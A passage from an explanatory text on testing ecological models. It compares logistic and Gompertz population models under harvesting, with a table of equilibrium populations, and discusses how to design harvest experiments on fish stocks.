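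An explanatory model's forecast score is more informative when compared with that of the best purely predictive model. Shmueli suggests that if the two scores are close, there may be little left to explain with the available measurements. If the explanatory model scores much worse, its theory probably omits something important. With short records, though, estimation error can also make a true theory score much worse. A researcher can roughly estimate the size of this effect by simulating short records from the theory and fitting the theory to them.

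Predictions about interventions test an explanation more directly. Two models may agree about an undisturbed population but disagree about what happens when someone changes it. In the next table, a logistic and a Gompertz population both have a ceiling of 1,000 without harvesting. The logistic has r = 0.5, and the Gompertz speed is set so that the two also agree at a harvest rate of 25 percent a year.

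| Yearly harvest rate | Logistic population settles at | Gompertz population settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 800 | 758 |
| 25% | 500 | 500 |
| 40% | 200 | 330 |
| 50% | 0 | 250 |

Years of accurate counts could not distinguish these models if the population was at its ceiling or had settled under a harvest rate of 25 percent. At 50 percent, however, one model predicts extinction and the other a stable population of 250. The beetle experiments tested their equations in a similar way.

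An ecologist can run this experiment in bottles or ponds, but hardly on a valuable fish stock. Comparing stocks that fleets already harvest at different rates is cheaper, but managers tend to allow higher rates where the fish breed faster. A heavily harvested stock may then look healthy because it was already productive, which would make heavy fishing seem safer than it is. Deliberately changing the rates by modest amounts, in several similar stocks chosen at random, would avoid most of this problem. However, modest changes also produce smaller differences between the models' predictions, which take more years of counts to detect.
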